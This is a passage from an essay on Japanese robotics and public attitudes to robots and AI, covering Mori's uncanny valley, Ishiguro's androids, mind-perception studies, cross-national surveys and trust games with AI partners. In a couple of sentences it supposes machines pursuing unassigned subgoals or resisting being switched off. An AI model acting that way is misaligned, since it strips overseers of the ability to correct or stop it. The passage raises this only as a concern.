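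Frumer finds the same attention to feelings in later Japanese robotics, where engineers made robots imitate agency and empathy so that consumers would grow attached to them. Kobayashi's 1995 *Study on the Face Robot for Active Human Interface*, for example, presented a robot face that could show surprise, fear, disgust, anger, happiness and sadness. Fumio Hara's team in Tokyo built a female head that recognised these expressions in people and responded with its own. MIT Technology Review's *How to Make a Robot Smile* reported that Hara wanted robots to "empathize" with people and make them more comfortable, though his robot, unlike Asada's hypothetical one, did not need to feel anything to do this.

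### Mori's uncanny valley

Masahiro Mori's 1970 essay warned that human likeness could also repel people. His graph plots *shinwakan*, a feeling of affinity or familiarity that can be positive or negative, against a thing's likeness to a human being, from 0 to 100 per cent. Affinity rises with likeness until the thing looks almost human, then drops below zero, into the "uncanny valley", and climbs again as the likeness approaches that of a healthy person.

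Mori gives the example of a prosthetic hand that looks real until someone shakes it and feels a cold, limp grip. Movement makes the peaks in his graph higher and the uncanny valley deeper. A robot at the 1970 Osaka exposition had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, and its smile turned creepy at half speed. Mori suspects that the eerie feeling is part of an instinct that protects people from nearby dangers such as corpses.

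Robertson (2020), in *No Place for Robots*, went back to the Japanese original, where Mori drew separate curves for still and moving things:

| Part of the curve | Still | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| First slope and peak | Stuffed animal | Industrial robot, humanoid robot |
| Valley | Mask of an emaciated man, corpse, realistic prosthetic hand | Zombie, powered prosthetic hand, physically disabled person |
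| Second slope | Ordinary doll, mask of an old man | Bunraku puppet, ill person, healthy person |

Mori based none of these positions on measurements, and the axes have no fixed intervals. He told Kageki (2012), in *An Uncanny Mind*, that the uncanny valley was an intuition. He had disliked wax figures since childhood, and the new electronic prosthetic hands gave him the same feeling. He described the valley as advice to designers more than as a scientific statement. He advised them to stop at the first peak, and in 2012 he still preferred Honda's ASIMO to robots that look exactly like people.

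Robertson considers it callous to place disabled people in the uncanny valley, and she objects to the assumption that everyone reacts alike. She also thinks Mori neglected how reactions change over time. She told CaMP Anthropology that someone startled by a prosthetic hand would recover in seconds. She searched Google Scholar and found four Japanese articles on the valley from 1970 to 2000, two of them by Mori, and 246 from 2010 to 2020. In English, she found about 10,000 from the past decade. Google Scholar probably misses many Japanese publications, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the valley has mainly interested people who write in English.

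### What later tests found

Tests of Mori's uncanny valley have produced mixed results. *Walking in the uncanny valley* (Destephe, Brandao and colleagues, 2015) cites two studies that support the valley and two that found little or no sign of it. Hiroshi Ishiguro was on the team for one of the negative studies. In another experiment, which used videos of thirteen robots, how eerie a robot seemed depended on more than its humanlike appearance. A study of children found that movement weakened the effect, although Mori had predicted that movement would strengthen it. Brain imaging showed more activity in the system for perceiving actions when people watched an android move than when they watched a person or a mechanical-looking robot. Mori replied that such evidence records the eerie feeling without explaining it.

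Some of the disagreement arises because researchers have measured the graph's *shinwakan* (affinity) as likeability, as familiarity and as the absence of eeriness, which do not necessarily rise and fall together. To confirm the curve, a study would have to measure human likeness separately from affinity and include enough nearly human cases to show affinity falling and then recovering.

Destephe and colleagues at Waseda University showed 47 French and 22 Japanese participants short online videos of the humanoid WABIAN-2R walking neutrally, happily or sadly, with movements modelled on professional actors. Participants rated how human, eerie and attractive the robot seemed. When the researchers plotted familiarity (eeriness reversed) against perceived humanness, they found a shallow valley, with familiarity between −0.12 and 0.84 on a scale from −3 to 3. This only weakly supports Mori's uncanny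 valley, because the points on their curve are different opinions of one robot rather than different objects, as on his.

The researchers predicted that Buddhist and Shinto traditions would make the Japanese participants find the robot less eerie, but they found no such effect of nationality. The French participants felt warmer towards robots in general and safer with them than the Japanese participants did, and rated this robot slightly more attractive (3.18 against 2.97 out of 5). Existing attitudes to robots affected eeriness more than nationality did. Twenty-two people recruited online cannot represent Japan, but the result does not fit the popular account. Attractiveness predicted whether participants would accept the robot in a job, with a correlation of 0.35, but eeriness did not.

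### Mori on robots and the Buddha

Mori's other well-known work on robots is religious. In *Does a Robot Have Buddhanature?* (2023), an excerpt adapted from his 1974 book *The Buddha in the Robot*, Mori reasons that if all things have buddhanature, then so do the machines he and his colleagues make. By buddhanature he means the principle that moves everything, which is present in rocks, bacteria and the wind, so having it doesn't give a robot any more of a mind than a rock has. Asked in 2012 whether a machine could have a mind, Mori told Kageki that nobody knows what a mind essentially is. His friend Ichiro Kato, who built WABOT, had thought that people could create a mind, but Mori did not.

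In the excerpt, Mori also writes that "to control, in effect, is to be controlled." A driver steers the car, but the car also forces the driver to move in certain ways. He then imagines a robot that looks for a socket when its battery runs low. The robot seems to act of its own free will, but its designer gave it the drive to recharge. Mori compares the robot's relationship with its designer to his own with the Buddha. He sees accidents and pollution caused by machines as a sign that people have failed to respect the machines' buddhanature.

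This describes cars and thermostats well, since they work only if people adapt to them. It is less helpful with instrumental convergence, where a machine pursues subgoals that no designer gave it. In *Hybridity of robotics and Buddhism*, Kimura (2015) found some of Mori's other statements puzzling, including one that a robot is already enlightened.

Schodt (2020), who interviewed Mori in 1986, recounts in *The Metaphysical Can Opener* that work on robots forced Mori to think about how the parts of a body relate to the whole and to the universe, and that this brought him to Buddhism. Mori's case therefore doesn't seem to show that Buddhism made Japanese engineers friendly to robots.

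### Ishiguro's android science

An android is a robot made to look human, whereas a humanoid only needs a human body plan. Ishiguro ignored Mori's advice and built androids. He modeled the first on his young daughter, and later ones, which he calls Geminoids, on himself and other adults.

In a lecture that Fujitsu published, Ishiguro describes his robot research as a way to understand humans. His slides from 2019 explain that people have brains that recognise people, so the ideal interface for a person is another person, and robots that deal with us should be at least partly humanlike. An android is also a research instrument, because a researcher can change its gaze or posture while keeping everything else the same, which no human actor can do reliably. Robertson describes one result from Ishiguro's group, that observers needed about two seconds to recognise an android that was making slight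 movements. The group concluded that very brief encounters avoid the uncanny valley.

Ishiguro tries to produce *sonzaikan*, the sense that somebody is there. In Nautilus' *How Human Is Human?* (2026), he called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation, "meaningless". It leaves out gestures and eye contact, and nobody has a definition of a human being to test against. He asks instead whether people feel a humanlike presence. His test has no agreed pass mark either, and two visitors to the same android may feel different things.

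The early Geminoids were remote-controlled. An operator in another room spoke through the android and moved its head, so Ishiguro could be present somewhere without his body. In his slides on the Geminoid, Ishiguro calls this an extension of existence and asks whether Ishiguro himself has Ishiguro's identity. Operators can come to feel that the android's body is their own. Osaka University's Symbiotic Intelligent Systems Research Center describes an experiment in which people controlled an android's body through a brain-machine interface. Watching it move was enough to produce this illusion, even without bodily sensation of the movement.

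Ishiguro has long argued that people never observe one another's minds, only behaviour that makes them believe in one. On this view, a robot doesn't need an inner mind to be treated as someone. The Osaka centre therefore wants robots that seem to people "as if they have desires, intentions, consciousness, and the self". It also remains interested in inner mechanisms, and has a ten-year plan to test hypotheses about the structure of human consciousness in robots. Ishiguro is right about how we come to believe in other minds, but our impressions can be wrong. A fully paralysed patient, for example, may give no impression of a mind and still have one.

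His recent androids make this distinction more important. Ishiguro (2024), in *AIと人間* ("AI and humans"), observes that large language models have enabled robots and on-screen characters to talk like people, and asks how we should deal with them. By 2026 his android double ran on such a model, drew on his books and interviews, and taught his classes. He told Nautilus that it was now cleverer than he was and that many students liked talking to it. Visitors who sensed a mind behind the remote-controlled Geminoid were right because a person was operating it, but students who talk to the new version can't assume it has an operator.

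Ishiguro seems untroubled that the boundary between humans and robots is blurring. In August 2026 he told MoN Takanawa (2026) that "humans will become robots", because people evolve through technology as well as genes. His pavilion at Expo 2025 had the same message.

### Japanese experiments on mind perception

Researchers often measure mind perception with a questionnaire that Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published in the United States in 2007. Respondents rate how capable something is of eighteen things, such as feeling hunger or making plans. The ratings fall along two dimensions, *experience* (the capacity to feel) and *agency* (the capacity to plan and act). People tend to grant moral rights to whatever they think has experience, and to hold whatever they think has agency responsible for its actions.

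Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, suspected that such questions work badly for robots, because someone may have a strong impression that an android is hungry and still answer no, knowing it is a machine. They asked 500 Japanese people to rate a friend, a baby, a frog, a tree, a communication robot, a supercomputer and a god, both on the American questions and on 21 pairs of adjectives such as cold and warm. The adjectives also produced two main dimensions, which the researchers called emotion and intelligence. Emotion correlated with experience at 0.80, and intelligence correlated with agency at 0.75.

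The new scale therefore works about as well as the old one. But the close match also suggests that knowledge distorted the old answers less than the researchers feared, at least when people saw only the words "communication robot" and no robot. Participants rated the robot and the supercomputer as having more agency than an adult friend. Robots were rated lower on agency in the 2007 survey. The researchers suggest a cultural difference, but computers also improved a good deal in the nine years between the two surveys, which could explain the higher ratings.

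Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, tested what changes how much mind people attribute to a robot. Participants read about HK-12, a relative's housework robot that had broken down. They were randomly assigned to versions of the story in which either they or the relative repaired the robot or moved it to the next room. They then rated its mental capacities, whether it had moral rights, and how reluctant they would be to harm it.

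Those who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than those who imagined moving it. If helping had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. There was no difference when the relative did the repair. People who imagined repairing the robot themselves also granted it more moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away while it still worked. They were no more reluctant to hit it with a bat, probably because hardly anyone wanted to. The researchers' explanation is that people understand a good deed as having someone who does it and someone who benefits, so after helping a robot they see it as someone who can benefit.

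The evidence for this is modest. The analysis covered 129 people, mostly students whom the researchers and their assistants knew, after 57 others were excluded, many of whom had not finished or could not recall the story. The participants responded to a story and did not meet a robot. On the full set of questions about experience, helping had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Participants who imagined helping HK-12 were also told that they "worried about" it, while those who imagined moving it were not, so imagined concern rather than helping might have produced the effect.

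The Osaka centre describes an experiment in which people talked to a real android. They found it more humanlike with a function that based its conversation on its own intentions and desires than without it.

### Trust without a mind

These experiments measure what people attribute to a machine, even one that does not exist, such as HK-12, so they leave open whether the machine is conscious. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues on Prosthetic Gods' *Are Chatbots Conscious?* that no single test has ever settled such questions, even for animals, and that evidence about behaviour and mechanisms has to accumulate slowly. Android research adds little to that evidence because the designers build in the behaviour, as they would in Asada's robot.

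The research shows how to make people see a mind in a machine, and this creates a risk. Takahashi and colleagues cite findings that people trust a machine more when they attribute a mind to it, and treat this as a way to build rapport. Ishiguro told Nautilus that people accept a message from a robot more readily than one from a human, whom they take time to trust. But a convincing face does not make a machine's advice better. Attachment could also make people slow to replace a system that should be replaced, as the reluctance to throw HK-12 away suggests. The Osaka laboratory now also studies children too young to know what a robot is. Osaka University lists a 2026 study of how a robot's praise affects the persistence of children aged 18 to 24 months.

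Companies have reasons to exploit people's tendency to see minds in machines. White and Katsuno (2022), in *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*, quote LOVOT's makers, who advertise the robot as designed "to be loved by you". *Agency, Politics, and Ideology in the Histories of Japanese Robotics* (2026) argues that companies' interest in selling a cure for loneliness helped drive such technology, and that talk of robots' agency lets the people behind them escape responsibility. A 2026 opinion article in MIT Technology Review, *AIの「意識」論争は何を隠しているか* ("What the debate over AI 'consciousness' is hiding"), similarly warns that treating AI as conscious could help companies avoid liability for harmful products.

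Mori recommended keeping robots visibly different from people. This prevents eeriness but not excessive attachment, since he thought people would feel a great deal of affection and no unease toward robots at the first peak of his uncanny valley curve. LOVOT, which nobody could mistake for a person, is close to what he recommended.

Part of Ishiguro's answer is that nobody is fooled. In the Fujitsu lecture he describes android copies of the comic storyteller Katsura Beichō and the television personality Matsuko Deluxe. He says audiences noticed at once that these were robots, then became absorbed and stopped caring. He also points to benefits, such as autistic children who can talk to robots but not to people. He thinks a robot should be a little less than human, to leave room for the imagination. Knowing that something is a machine keeps people from mistaking it for a human, but it doesn't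 tell them who wrote its words or whether they are true, and an audience that has stopped caring is less likely to ask.

Ishiguro's team is building an android of the novelist Natsume Sōseki, who was violent towards his family, and the researchers argued over whether the android should show this side of him. Ishiguro proposed treating it like a statue, which presents only a person's good side. That is defensible in a memorial, but people who talk with an android may think they are getting to know the man.

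The Osaka centre has a group for sociology, ethics and philosophy alongside its engineers. Tanibe and colleagues want social scientists and engineers to work together before anyone writes rules on how to treat robots. Such collaborations could test the worry about trust by having androids and plain machines give people the same advice, some of it wrong, and counting how often people notice the errors.

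## Surveys of attitudes to robots and AI

Since the early 2000s, researchers have used questionnaires to compare Japanese attitudes to robots with those in other countries. Japanese respondents feel warmer towards robots in some surveys and worry more in others, but the differences are usually small.

### How the NARS works

Most of these comparisons use the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS), which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues developed in Japan from anxieties that people had described in their own words. It has fourteen statements in three parts, all of which appear in Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale and Reactions to Robot Behaviour*. One from each part gives the flavour:

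- Interaction (six statements): "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot."
- Social influence (five statements): "I am concerned that robots would be a bad influence on children."
- Emotion (three statements): "If robots had emotions I would be able to make friends with them."

Respondents answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The emotion statements express positive feelings about robots, so researchers reverse those answers, turning a 5 into a 1. They add up or average the answers in each part, and a higher score means a more negative attitude. Someone who answers 2 to every statement about social influence scores 10 out of 25, or an average of 2. An average below 3 means a person mostly disagrees with the negative statements, so one country can be "more negative" than another even though people in both are fairly relaxed about robots.

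The scale predicts some reactions to real robots. Syrdal and colleagues had 28 people at a British university share a room with a robot that brought them a pen. Those who scored higher on the scale's statements about actual encounters felt less comfortable close to the robot, with correlations of about 0.45. But the researchers warn that comparing raw scores across cultures is problematic.

### The early comparisons

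For *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (2005), Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues gave the NARS to 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands, most of them students. The Japanese were more worried than the others about robots' influence on society, although the researchers had expected them to be especially positive. The groups did not differ on the scale's other two parts.

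*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) extended the comparison to 467 people from seven countries. The Americans were the least negative about interacting with robots and the Mexicans the most negative, though only 21 Mexicans took part. The Japanese were less negative than the Germans about interacting with robots and about robots' social influence, but more negative about emotions in interactions with robots.

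Later writers have overstated these findings. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) says Bartneck's group found the Japanese far more concerned about robots' social impact than Americans and the Dutch. But the 2005 survey had no American participants. In the 2007 survey, the Japanese scored higher than the Americans on social influence (2.63 against 2.32), but the difference was not statistically significant.

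When Diana and colleagues compared Japanese and Dutch people, the Dutch were more negative. In the first experiment, the groups differed on the emotion part, where the Dutch scored 10.67 out of 15 and the Japanese 8.59. In the second, they differed on the interaction part, where the Dutch scored 14.21 out of 30 and the Japanese 11.67. Neither experiment found a difference on social influence, the only part on which the two nationalities had differed in 2005.

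Other early results are mixed. In *Who like androids more*, Bartneck (2008) found that Americans liked the robots they were shown more than Japanese participants did. But in MacDorman and colleagues' survey of university staff, the Japanese men reported slightly warmer feelings towards robots than the American men did. Both groups preferred people to robots, the Japanese men by 1.76 points on a seven-point scale and the American men by 2.23.

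### Humanoids and cruelty to robots

Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, in *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*, found the clearest difference in the direction the popular account predicts. In early 2014 they surveyed 100 people in each country through a polling company, with equal numbers of men and women, half in their twenties and half in their fifties. The questionnaire, which they named after the "Frankenstein syndrome", was specifically about humanoids. British respondents had more negative feelings about them than Japanese respondents did, and nationality accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the scores.

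The details fit the popular account less well. Three statements covered deeper objections, such as that developing humanoids is blasphemous. If Christianity made Westerners uneasy about humanoids, the British should have agreed with these statements more than the Japanese did, but there was no significant difference. Young British people also had the highest hopes for humanoids of any group. The nine statements that made up "negative feelings" included the view that the makers of humanoids should compensate people hurt in accidents, which someone enthusiastic about humanoids could also believe.

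In a larger survey on moral concern, *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (2023), Ikari, Sato and colleagues showed pictures of three humanoids to 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan. Participants rated how acceptable it was to mistreat such a robot in thirteen situations, for example by firing a pellet gun at it. The Japanese participants found the mistreatment less acceptable by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized difference.

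The researchers expected religion to explain part of this. Religious belief was associated with slightly less concern for robots in the United States and slightly more in Japan. Two related attitudes mattered more. Americans who saw human beings as the centre of the world cared less about robots (a standardised coefficient of −0.22). Japanese people who tended to treat objects as if they were alive cared more (0.19), while Americans with the same habit cared slightly less (−0.06). The two countries did not differ in how common this habit was, so the Japanese weren't more concerned about robots simply because they were more animistic, contrary to the popular account.

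The survey is the best evidence here of a difference between Japan and the United States, because it was large and its participants came from varied backgrounds. But it doesn't measure fondness, since people can think it wrong to damage an object they have no affection for. Ikari and colleagues also did not ask about cruelty to people, so they could not check whether the Japanese participants judged all such behaviour more harshly.

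### Germany and Japan in 2026

The newest comparison, *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, surveyed Germans and Japanese about a robot they might pass in the street. Researchers recruited participants through a survey company, social media and email, and kept the answers of the 176 Germans and 169 Japanese who passed two attention checks. Everyone saw one picture of a cleaning robot about a metre tall, read a description of an encounter with it, and then said whether they would accept such robots in their city.

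Both groups largely would, the Germans slightly more so. These are the average answers on scales from 1 to 7, and all the differences are statistically significant:

| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 5.74 | 5.44 |
| Trust | 5.25 | 5.00 |
| Joy | 4.44 | 4.00 |
| Expected enjoyment | 4.81 | 5.07 |
| Fear | 2.21 | 2.77 |
| Disgust | 1.77 | 2.22 |
| Physical threat | 2.52 | 3.27 |
| Emotional threat | 2.38 | 3.19 |
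| Cognitive threat | 2.64 | 3.30 |

The gap in acceptance was only about a fifth of a standard deviation and barely reached significance in a study that compared the countries on 21 measures. The gaps in threat were larger, at more than half a standard deviation for emotional threat. The groups did not differ significantly in how useful or warm they found the robot, how interested they were in it, or how humanlike they wanted it to be.

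The researchers also used a statistical method that infers from the pattern of answers which factors influence others. In both countries, trust and the sense that other people approve of such robots had the largest overall effects on acceptance. Experience with robots affected acceptance indirectly, through other feelings. The method can suggest causes, but it can miss influences that nobody measured, and the participants answered only once. The result also concerns a single cleaning robot, not a companion robot.

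### Why the results conflict

Many of the samples represent their countries poorly. About half the participants in the 2007 survey came from online communities for owners and fans of Sony's robot dog. Fans made up 60 per cent of the Japanese participants but 38 per cent of the Germans, and fans were more positive about robots, so recruitment may explain part of the difference between those countries. MacDorman and colleagues criticised such samples, but 95 per cent of their own Japanese participants were men. Diana and colleagues excluded 210 of their 389 Japanese recruits for incomplete answers, compared with 60 of 280 Dutch recruits. The people who finished may have been more patient with computers, and perhaps with robots, than those who did not.

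Translation causes problems too. One English NARS statement is that something bad might happen if robots "developed into living beings". The Japanese original, included in Bartneck's *Negative Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (NARS) Translations*, is about robots coming closer to living things, which is much easier to imagine. The Japanese answer for "agree" also means something more like "I suppose so", and may be easier to choose. When Syrdal and colleagues tested the English version, they dropped three of the fourteen statements because they did not fit with the rest, and the remaining statements formed different groups from those in the Japanese version.

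Researchers who use the same scale may define its subscales differently. Both of Bartneck's surveys give "I would feel relaxed talking with robots" as an example of the interaction subscale, but Syrdal and colleagues list it under emotion. If the two teams also scored it differently, a difference reported under "emotion" in one paper might belong under "interaction" in the other.

People in different countries also use rating scales differently. In 1995 Chen, Lee and Stevenson found that Japanese students chose the middle of a scale more often than North American students, who chose the ends more often. The German and Japanese figures seem to follow a similar pattern. On almost every rating where the groups differed significantly, including acceptance, trust, fear and threat, the Japanese average was closer to the middle. The exception was expected enjoyment. A habit of avoiding strong answers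 would make Japanese respondents seem both less accepting and more afraid, even if they felt the same as the Germans. In the 2007 survey, too, the Japanese averages were closer to the middle than the American ones on all three parts of the NARS.

Participants may also have had different robots in mind. The NARS does not define a robot, so one person may picture a factory arm and another Astro Boy. Nomura and colleagues described humanoids in words, while Ikari and colleagues showed pictures of them. Someone could welcome a cleaning robot but dislike an android, or the reverse.

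Finally, the surveys span about twenty years. Bartneck's group suggested that the Japanese were worried because they saw more robots and knew their shortcomings. This was plausible at the time, because MacDorman and colleagues' Japanese participants had much more experience of robots. But Ikari and colleagues found no difference in exposure between the two countries, and in the 2026 survey the Japanese had less experience of robots than the Germans, so greater familiarity can't explain why they reported more fear.

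Japanese respondents' average answers in these surveys were mostly favourable to robots, but the surveys do not support the popular claim that the Japanese public is unusually fond of them, nor do they show that it is unusually afraid. The popular claim has better support on two narrower points. Japanese respondents had fewer negative feelings about humanoids than British respondents did, and they objected more than Americans to mistreating them.

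### Opinion polls on AI

Polls on AI have larger samples and cover more countries, but they mostly ask about products and services, and people may picture a chatbot when they answer. Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026, according to Malay Mail (2026). It asked separately whether AI products excited people and whether they made people nervous, so a person could say yes to both. The Japanese figures below come from PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026), and the others from Malay Mail, Ipsos (2026) and Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

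| | Excited (%) | Nervous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 79 | 63 |
| Thailand | 77 | 61 |
| Singapore | 61 | 58 |
| Average of all 32 countries | 51 | 50 |
| Japan | 47 | 31 |
| New Zealand | 40 | 65 |
| Australia | 36 | 67 |
| Great Britain | 29 | 62 |

Japan stands out for its lack of worry. Japanese respondents were half as likely as British ones to be nervous, but they were also slightly less excited than the average. This may again partly reflect a reluctance to give strong answers. Far more people were excited in China (83 per cent) and South Korea (74 per cent). The American figure was 33 per cent.

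The differences within East Asia are a reason not to treat results from one country as evidence about another. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI, and more important to connect with it, than European Americans did. The same result in Japan would matter a good deal for alignment, but the survey had no Japanese respondents.

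The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as the country does. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people whether they were mainly concerned about AI, mainly excited or equally both. No more than three in ten people in any country were mainly excited, so the Japanese share must have been well below the 47 per cent in the Ipsos poll. The two results are compatible because many people who are excited about AI are also concerned about it.

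In the Ipsos poll, 45 per cent of Japanese respondents said that AI had significantly changed their daily lives, and Pew found that around half of Japanese adults had heard a lot about AI. Neither figure measures how often people use it. Comparable recent figures on how far the Japanese trust AI are missing, and trust can't be inferred from excitement or use, since people often use things they don't trust.

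Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* reports a Japanese poll in which 24.9 per cent of respondents expected more advanced AI to replace their friends and families, while 65.1 per cent did not. The share who expected this was around 30 per cent in every age group under 60, so it must have been much lower among older people, for whom companies and ministries have often promoted companion robots. The question was about what people expected, so some of those who said yes may have dreaded it.

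Nervousness about AI products is also a poor measure of concern about alignment. Someone may be nervous about losing a job or being cheated by a fake video without ever having thought about a system that resists being switched off. A calm public may have considered that risk and dismissed it, or may never have heard of it.

### What experts think

Surveys of the public can't show what researchers believe, and in Japan the two groups' views have differed. Arisa Ema, who studies technology and society at the University of Tokyo, worked with colleagues from several fields to survey how far people would entrust tasks to machines. *Automated driving, nursing, disaster prevention* (Ema, Akiya and colleagues, 2016) reports two rounds of the survey, in December 2015 and February 2016. Respondents included technical experts, the public, policy makers, researchers in the humanities and social sciences,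 and science fiction writers and editors. Ema's *Relationships between humans and machines* reports that their answers differed by profession.

The public was more inclined than the other groups to say that only humans should act. Researchers working on intelligent machines leaned the other way, as did science fiction writers. Between 10 and 15 per cent of the public said they did not know, compared with at most 5 per cent in any professional group. So the views of enthusiastic Japanese roboticists may be a poor guide to what other Japanese people want. But the survey is now more than ten years old, and its respondents, who had never used a capable chatbot, might answer differently today. It also covered which jobs to give machines, not whether people could lose control of them.

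The best-known comparison of Asian and North American AI researchers is just as old. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 352 replied. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave it an even chance of happening within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it an even chance within 74 years. AI has progressed since then, so these forecasts are a poor guide to what either group expects now. "Asia" is also too broad a category for inferring what Japanese researchers thought, and expecting powerful AI soon does not mean expecting it to be dangerous.

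There seems to be no recent survey that compares Japanese and North American AI researchers' views on timelines, loss of control or the chance of human extinction. Such a survey would be fairly easy to run, since conference organisers know where authors work, but it would need enough Japanese respondents to report their answers separately from those of other researchers in Asia.

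## Experiments on how people treat machines in Japan and abroad

People who say they like robots may still cheat one for money. Researchers can observe this in economic games where a participant earns more by treating a partner badly. Two teams have run such games in both Japan and the United States, with conflicting results. Other researchers have timed how quickly people associate robots with good or bad things, and found little difference between countries.

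### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

Earlier experiments in the United States and Britain found that people take advantage of a cooperative machine more readily than of a cooperative person, a tendency called algorithm exploitation. Suppose two cars approach from opposite directions on a road narrowed by a broken-down lorry. They can pass each other if both slow down, but a driver who expects the other car to slow down can save a few seconds by pushing through. If the other car drives itself and always gives way, drivers may push through every time. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues tested whether algorithm exploitation also occurs in Japan in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025).

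Researchers recruited 600 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site in the summer of 2021 and compared them with 604 people from an earlier American study. Each participant played one game once, for real money, with either another participant or an AI.

In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points. Otherwise the second player chooses either to give both players 70 points or to keep 100 and leave the first player with nothing. A point was worth ¥2 in Japan, so a selfish second player earned ¥200 instead of ¥140. On average, the first player earns more by trusting than by stopping only if second players share more than about 43 per cent of the time, because 43 per cent of 70 is about 30.

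In the other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect.

The researchers programmed the AI to cooperate as often as human participants had in the same role. These are the percentages of participants who cooperated:

| | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
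|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68 | 79 | 74 | 78 |
| Trust game, second player | 66 | 56 | 75 | 34 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41 | 42 | 49 | 36 |

As first players, Japanese and American participants trusted the AI about equally often. They differed as second players, when they knew their partner had already cooperated. Americans were less than half as likely to share with an AI as with a person, while Japanese participants were only ten percentage points less likely. At these rates, an AI that trusted its partner would average about 39 points a game in Japan, more than it would get by ending the game immediately, but only 24 in the United States, which is less than it would get by doing so.

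Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that Japanese participants would also exploit the AI, though possibly less than Americans did. They found no statistically significant exploitation in Japan, but "absent", the word used in their abstract, is too strong. When they pooled the second players in the Trust game with the Prisoner's Dilemma players who expected cooperation, 61 per cent of the Japanese had cooperated with an AI and 69 per cent with a person. If a gap of that size is real, the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting it.

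There is better evidence that Japanese participants exploited the AI less than American participants did. If the two countries did not differ, a gap as large as the one between their second players in the Trust game would arise by chance about six times in a thousand. The Prisoner's Dilemma alone showed no significant difference between the countries.

The Japanese participants treated human partners no better than the Americans did, so they were not simply more cooperative. They were also no more optimistic about the AI. Among second players in the Trust game, 70 per cent of the Japanese had predicted that the AI would cooperate, compared with 83 per cent of the Americans.

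### Guilt after the game

Once participants knew the outcome, they rated six emotions from 0 to 6. Those who had exploited an AI reported an average guilt of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. The Japanese were also angrier, more disappointed and less happy, though their happiness still averaged 5.1, against 5.7 for the Americans. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a person (1.5) than an AI, while the Japanese felt about equally guilty in both cases.

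This result probably isn't due to the Japanese tendency to avoid the ends of rating scales, which complicates the surveys. When both partners had cooperated, Japanese participants gave extreme ratings as readily as Americans did.

Karpus and colleagues suggest that guilt may discourage people in Japan from exploiting machines. But the guilt ratings came from people who had exploited their partner, so they can't show that guilt stopped anyone. People who expected to feel very guilty would presumably have cooperated and been left out of this group.

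Publicity for the study went beyond its data. AlphaGalileo's press release *Philosophy* contrasts Japan with "the United States and Europe" and refers to robots, but the comparison had no European participants, and the partner was a program without a body. In the release, Karpus conjectures that driverless taxis might take off in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York. This would require drivers and cyclists to behave in traffic as they do in an anonymous game over ¥60, and the taxis would also need permits and customers.

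### Machines with faces

An earlier experiment found the same bias against machines in both countries. For *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) had 468 people in the United States and 477 in Japan play twenty rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told participants that their partner was either another person or an autonomous machine. In fact, the partner was always the same script, which defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move.

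The partner had a virtual face, typical of either Japan or the United States, which reacted to each round. Some faces showed joy after both players cooperated and regret after the partner exploited the participant. Others did the opposite, and a third group stayed neutral.

When their partner's face looked foreign, participants cooperated in 41 per cent of rounds with supposed humans and 34 per cent with supposed machines. When the face looked like one from their own country, there was no significant gap. The partner's emotional expressions had a larger effect. Participants cooperated in about 45 per cent of rounds when the expressions were cooperative and 29 per cent when they were competitive. Cooperative expressions also removed the significant gap between humans and foreign-looking machines. None of these effects differed significantly between Japanese and American participants.

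The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Karpus and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries in the Prisoner's Dilemma either. Someone who defects in that game may be exploiting their partner or guarding against a partner they expect to defect. The second player in the Trust game has no need to guard against defection, because the partner has already taken the risk. In de Melo and Terada's experiment, the scripted partner also began by defecting, so participants had little reason to feel they were betraying its trust. Perhaps the Japanese are more considerate than Americans only towards a machine that has clearly cooperated first. This fits both sets of results, but it is an explanation after the fact. In the 2019 experiment, 59 per cent of the Americans were aged 22 to 34, compared with 16 per cent of the Japanese, and this could also have hidden a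 difference between the countries.

The review *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies in which artificial partners performed as well as human ones. People were less generous to the artificial partners and felt less moral obligation towards them, but trusted them about as much. The Americans in the Trust game fit this pattern well, trusting the AI when they moved first and exploiting it when they moved second.

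### What reaction times show

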